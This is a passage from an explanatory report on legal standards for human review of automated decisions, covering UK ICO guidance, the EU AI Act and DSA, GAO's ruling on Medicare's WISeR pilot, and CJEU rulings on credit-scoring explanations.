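The European Commission proposed to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. A draft compromise among national governments in early 2026 appears to have dropped that change, as EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

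### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, subject to safeguards, and the change has applied since 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, are still restricted.

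Under the amended UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fills in the details in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

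- review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

Reviewers should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Helping to design the system isn't enough either.

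In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO also describes a hiring manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager reads the green candidates' answers carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, so the same manager can make both human and automated decisions.

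This approach would cause problems for many of the systems in earlier sections. The ICO includes approving access to a benefit among its examples of decisions with a legal effect, so an insurer whose software approves easy claims and refers the rest to staff may face legal questions about the approvals as well as the refusals. In Washington state and in Medicare's WISeR pilot, by contrast, the rule on human review covers only denials.

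### The AI Act and complaints to platforms

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the reviewer's job. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the obligations for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

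Annex III lists credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. However, the credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and there is no entry for content moderation, so Article 14 will not cover much of the screening done by banks and social networks.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove a post without any human involvement and requires a person only if the user complains. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This seems to let software handle most of a complaint, since supervising a decision can involve much less work than making it.

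### Who decides in Medicare's WISeR pilot

In the US, a dispute about who decides arose under a law that requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The agency that runs Medicare hadn't sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR, and four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether it should have.

The health department argued that the notice was only guidance and didn't change what Medicare covers. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) replied that guidance can be a rule, and then considered an exception for procedural rules that don't substantially affect people outside the agency.

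GAO found that the exception didn't apply, partly because the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority". Medicare's regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they are "bound by" what the WISeR companies determine. GAO compared this with a 1982 case in which the government stopped home health agencies from sending claims directly to the health secretary and made them use contractors instead. A federal appeals court held that this change of decision-maker substantially affected the agencies' rights.

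GAO added that the change could affect outcomes, because the companies use new technology and earn money from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. The regional contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews.

This finding is narrow. GAO described a transfer from one set of contractors to another, not from people to software. It noted that licensed clinicians make the final denials and treated this as a measure to reduce inaccuracy. It called the pilot's effects on coverage unclear, but it needed to show only that the change could affect decisions. It didn't rule on whether any denial was wrong or whether the clinicians' reviews were genuine.

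The decision also did not stop the programme. A rule loses its effect if Congress enacts a resolution disapproving it (GAO, *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*). A GAO opinion can open a fast-track procedure for such a resolution once a member has the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (Brannon and Carey, 2024, *The Congressional Review Act*). Senator Ron Wyden had this one printed on 14 May. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up the resolution, and Hanson reports that WISeR is still running.

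GAO and the CJEU both based their conclusions on whose judgement determined the decision, not on which organisation formally issued it. The regional contractors are the clearer case because the rules require them to follow someone else's determination, whereas SCHUFA's clients were free to ignore the score but rarely did.

### The human as cover

Critics argue that organisations add a nominal human reviewer to avoid responsibility for the algorithm. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They quote Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that human oversight policies give agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm. On this view, a weak reviewer can be worse than none, because promising oversight makes it easier to introduce a system that people would otherwise have rejected.

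SCHUFA's claim that its clients made the decisions fits this account, and so does the case of the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. The ICO's findings suggest a less deliberate version, closer to wishful thinking than to a plan to deceive, though the difference matters little to a rejected candidate. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed they were using software to support decisions, but the evidence showed that many decisions were solely automated in practice.

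The law also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role. The ICO tells employers to choose between meaningful human involvement in every decision, which takes staff time, and the safeguards for automated decisions, which include informing people and letting them contest the result. An organisation can avoid both the staff time and the safeguards by claiming that its reviewers are meaningfully involved when they are not. A regulator can detect this only by examining how reviewers work, as the ICO did, because the organisation's written policy will probably mention a human whether or not the involvement is meaningful.

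### The right to an explanation

In SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a credit agency could owe people an explanation. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the court described what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too weak.

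The company's explanation made little sense. According to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database, it sent her a score showing very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

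The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it didn't adopt the expert's list as a general standard. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually used, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the score the company sent her differed from the one behind the refusal, it has to explain the difference.

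The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 more monthly income or two fewer late payments. She could then check whether the lender has her income right, and she would know what to change before applying again.

This kind of explanation can also reveal part of the formula. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the change needed in any one input is the shortfall divided by that input's weight. If each extra €20 of income adds a point and each late payment subtracts five, an applicant ten points short would need either €200 more income or two fewer late payments. From those two figures she can work out that one late payment lowers her score as much as €100 of income raises it, without seeing either weight. For a more complicated model,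 the comparison might hold only for people very like her.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to reveal. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, notes that a country can't have a law that, as a rule, denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

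The ruling covers only automated decisions under Article 22, so an organisation that adds a genuinely involved reviewer may have less to explain. If the reviewer reads the same file and tends to miss the same things as the algorithm, the person affected loses a right to an explanation without getting a better decision.

### Disclosure when a person makes the decision

French law avoids this problem for decisions by public bodies. Its code on relations between the public and the administration covers individual decisions made on the basis of an algorithm, even if an official makes the final decision. The notice must mention the algorithm. On request, the authority must then explain in an intelligible form:

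- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it used, and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations the algorithm carried out

This is closer to the Austrian expert's list than to the CJEU's standard. The first item is particularly useful because a claimant who learns that an official followed the score without looking at anything else has much better grounds for appeal than one who learns only the weights.

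But the exceptions are broad. Authorities can withhold information that would reveal legally protected secrets, threaten public security or interfere with detecting and preventing offences. A benefits agency could use the last exception to keep its fraud model private. French universities also have an exception that protects the secrecy of their admissions committees' deliberations. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council upheld it on the condition that each university publishes its criteria afterwards and says how far it used algorithms.

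The DSA gives users less detail but applies to far more decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must send its author a statement of reasons giving the facts it relied on, the rule it thinks the post broke and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. It doesn't have to reveal a score or threshold, so the author learns that software removed the post but not whether it was a borderline case.

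Article 86 of the AI Act will add a similar rule for high-risk uses. It gives people harmed by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. Like the French rule, it covers decisions where a person made the final decision.

### Fraudsters and trade secrets

The strongest objection to these duties is that explanations also help dishonest people cheat. A letter telling an honest claimant that an original receipt would have cleared the claim would also show a fraudster what to forge. The UK's benefits department used this argument when it refused to disclose which ages and nationalities its model selected more often.

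The two credit agencies, by contrast, relied on trade secrecy. Disclosing a few facts about one applicant usually does a company little harm, because a competitor wants the whole model, but a fraudster may need only one fact, such as the amount below which nobody checks a claim. Rules that protect trade secrets can therefore be badly suited to stopping fraud, and vice versa.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much people adapt, which no court measured in these cases. In the worked example, the insurer's reviewers stop 680 frauds and wrongly refuse about 149 honest claimants at the looser threshold. If explanations helped a tenth of the 800 flagged fraudsters avoid a flag next time, reviewers would stop 612 frauds, or 68 fewer. If the same explanations helped half of the 149 honest claimants win an appeal, about 75 people would get money they were owed. Both fractions are invented,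 but an insurer could estimate them by sending fuller explanations to a random sample of claimants.

Keeping a model secret also gives it limited protection, because someone with many stolen cards can learn a threshold by making small payments and seeing which ones go through. Secrecy slows them down, but it makes the threshold even harder to work out for an honest customer, who sees only one refusal.

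One way for organisations to limit the risk is to give the details to a regulator or court, as the CJEU requires in trade-secret disputes, so that an outsider can check the model without publishing it. However, the person being judged then depends on that outsider to notice errors in their case. The process can also be slow. In the Austrian dispute, a court ruled in the woman's favour in 2019, but she was still trying to get the explanation when the CJEU gave its judgment in 2025.

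An organisation can also publish error rates without publishing weights. A claimant who learns that 14% of flags are correct can see that a flag is weak evidence, but the figure is of very little use to a fraudster. The DSA requires large-scale disclosure of this kind, although platforms' published figures are hard to compare.

Explaining the individual case is more useful to the person but riskier. The risk is smallest when the explanation concerns facts that are hard to change or easy to verify. For example, telling someone that the system has the wrong employment dates helps them correct the record, and a fraudster can't exploit it if the insurer confirms the dates with the employer. The DSA instead exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content as a category from its requirement to give statements of reasons, so platforms don't have to tell spammers how to avoid detection.

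### Whether the reviewer knows anything extra

None of these legal standards measures what the theory and experiments suggest is most important for accuracy, which is whether the reviewer has evidence or judgement that the algorithm lacks:

| Standard | What counts | Is independent evidence required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the final decision depends on the score | No |
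| ICO draft guidance | Authority, training, timing and attention to the relevant data | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | No |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervising decisions on complaints | No, though the complaint may contain some |
| GAO's WISeR decision | Whose determination binds the payer | No |

The ICO's criteria could even increase the overlap, because they direct reviewers to the data behind the decision. In one of its examples, software flags an employee for repeated lateness and a manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was wrong, the manager would see the same wrong times and would have to ask the employee or a colleague to discover the error.

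In a better example from the ICO, a recruiter weighs the software's scores together with other material, such as candidates' CVs. The ICO doesn't require this extra material, though it came closer in 2019 when it said that reviewers must also consider "other additional factors". Separate evidence also matters to the UK's statutory question about profiling, since a reviewer who relies on it will usually depend less on the profile.

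Regulators have tended to look for signs of blind agreement. In 2019, the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated (Data Protection Report, 2019). This standard would identify a reviewer who approves a queue of cases without reading them, but not one who spends 20 minutes on every file and repeats the algorithm's mistakes. The swapping test, which checks whether experts' decisions contain information missing from the recorded data, would reveal more, but it needs reliable data on outcomes.

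Article 14's warning about automation bias has a similar limitation. A warning against over-reliance could lead people like Agarwal's radiologists to underweight the algorithm even more, without stopping them from counting shared evidence twice.

A reviewer who meets every item on the ICO's list may still not reduce errors, though organisations and governments often present human review as protection against them. Human review also has other purposes, such as accountability.

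A reviewer is most likely to receive new evidence when someone contests a decision. Under European guidance cited by the ICO, the reviewer should then consider any additional information the person provides. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded her income as too low can send payslips that the algorithm never had. Disclosure to the person being judged can therefore improve the human review, as well as being a right in itself.

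Under the Data Protection Act 2018, as amended, UK law-enforcement bodies can skip the usual safeguards, including telling the person about the decision, when this is necessary to avoid harming a criminal investigation or crime prevention. If they do, a human must be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Secrecy may be unavoidable when a warning would let a suspect destroy evidence. But a person who doesn't know about the decision can't correct the facts behind it, so the reviewer has to look for new evidence elsewhere or rely on the file the algorithm already used.
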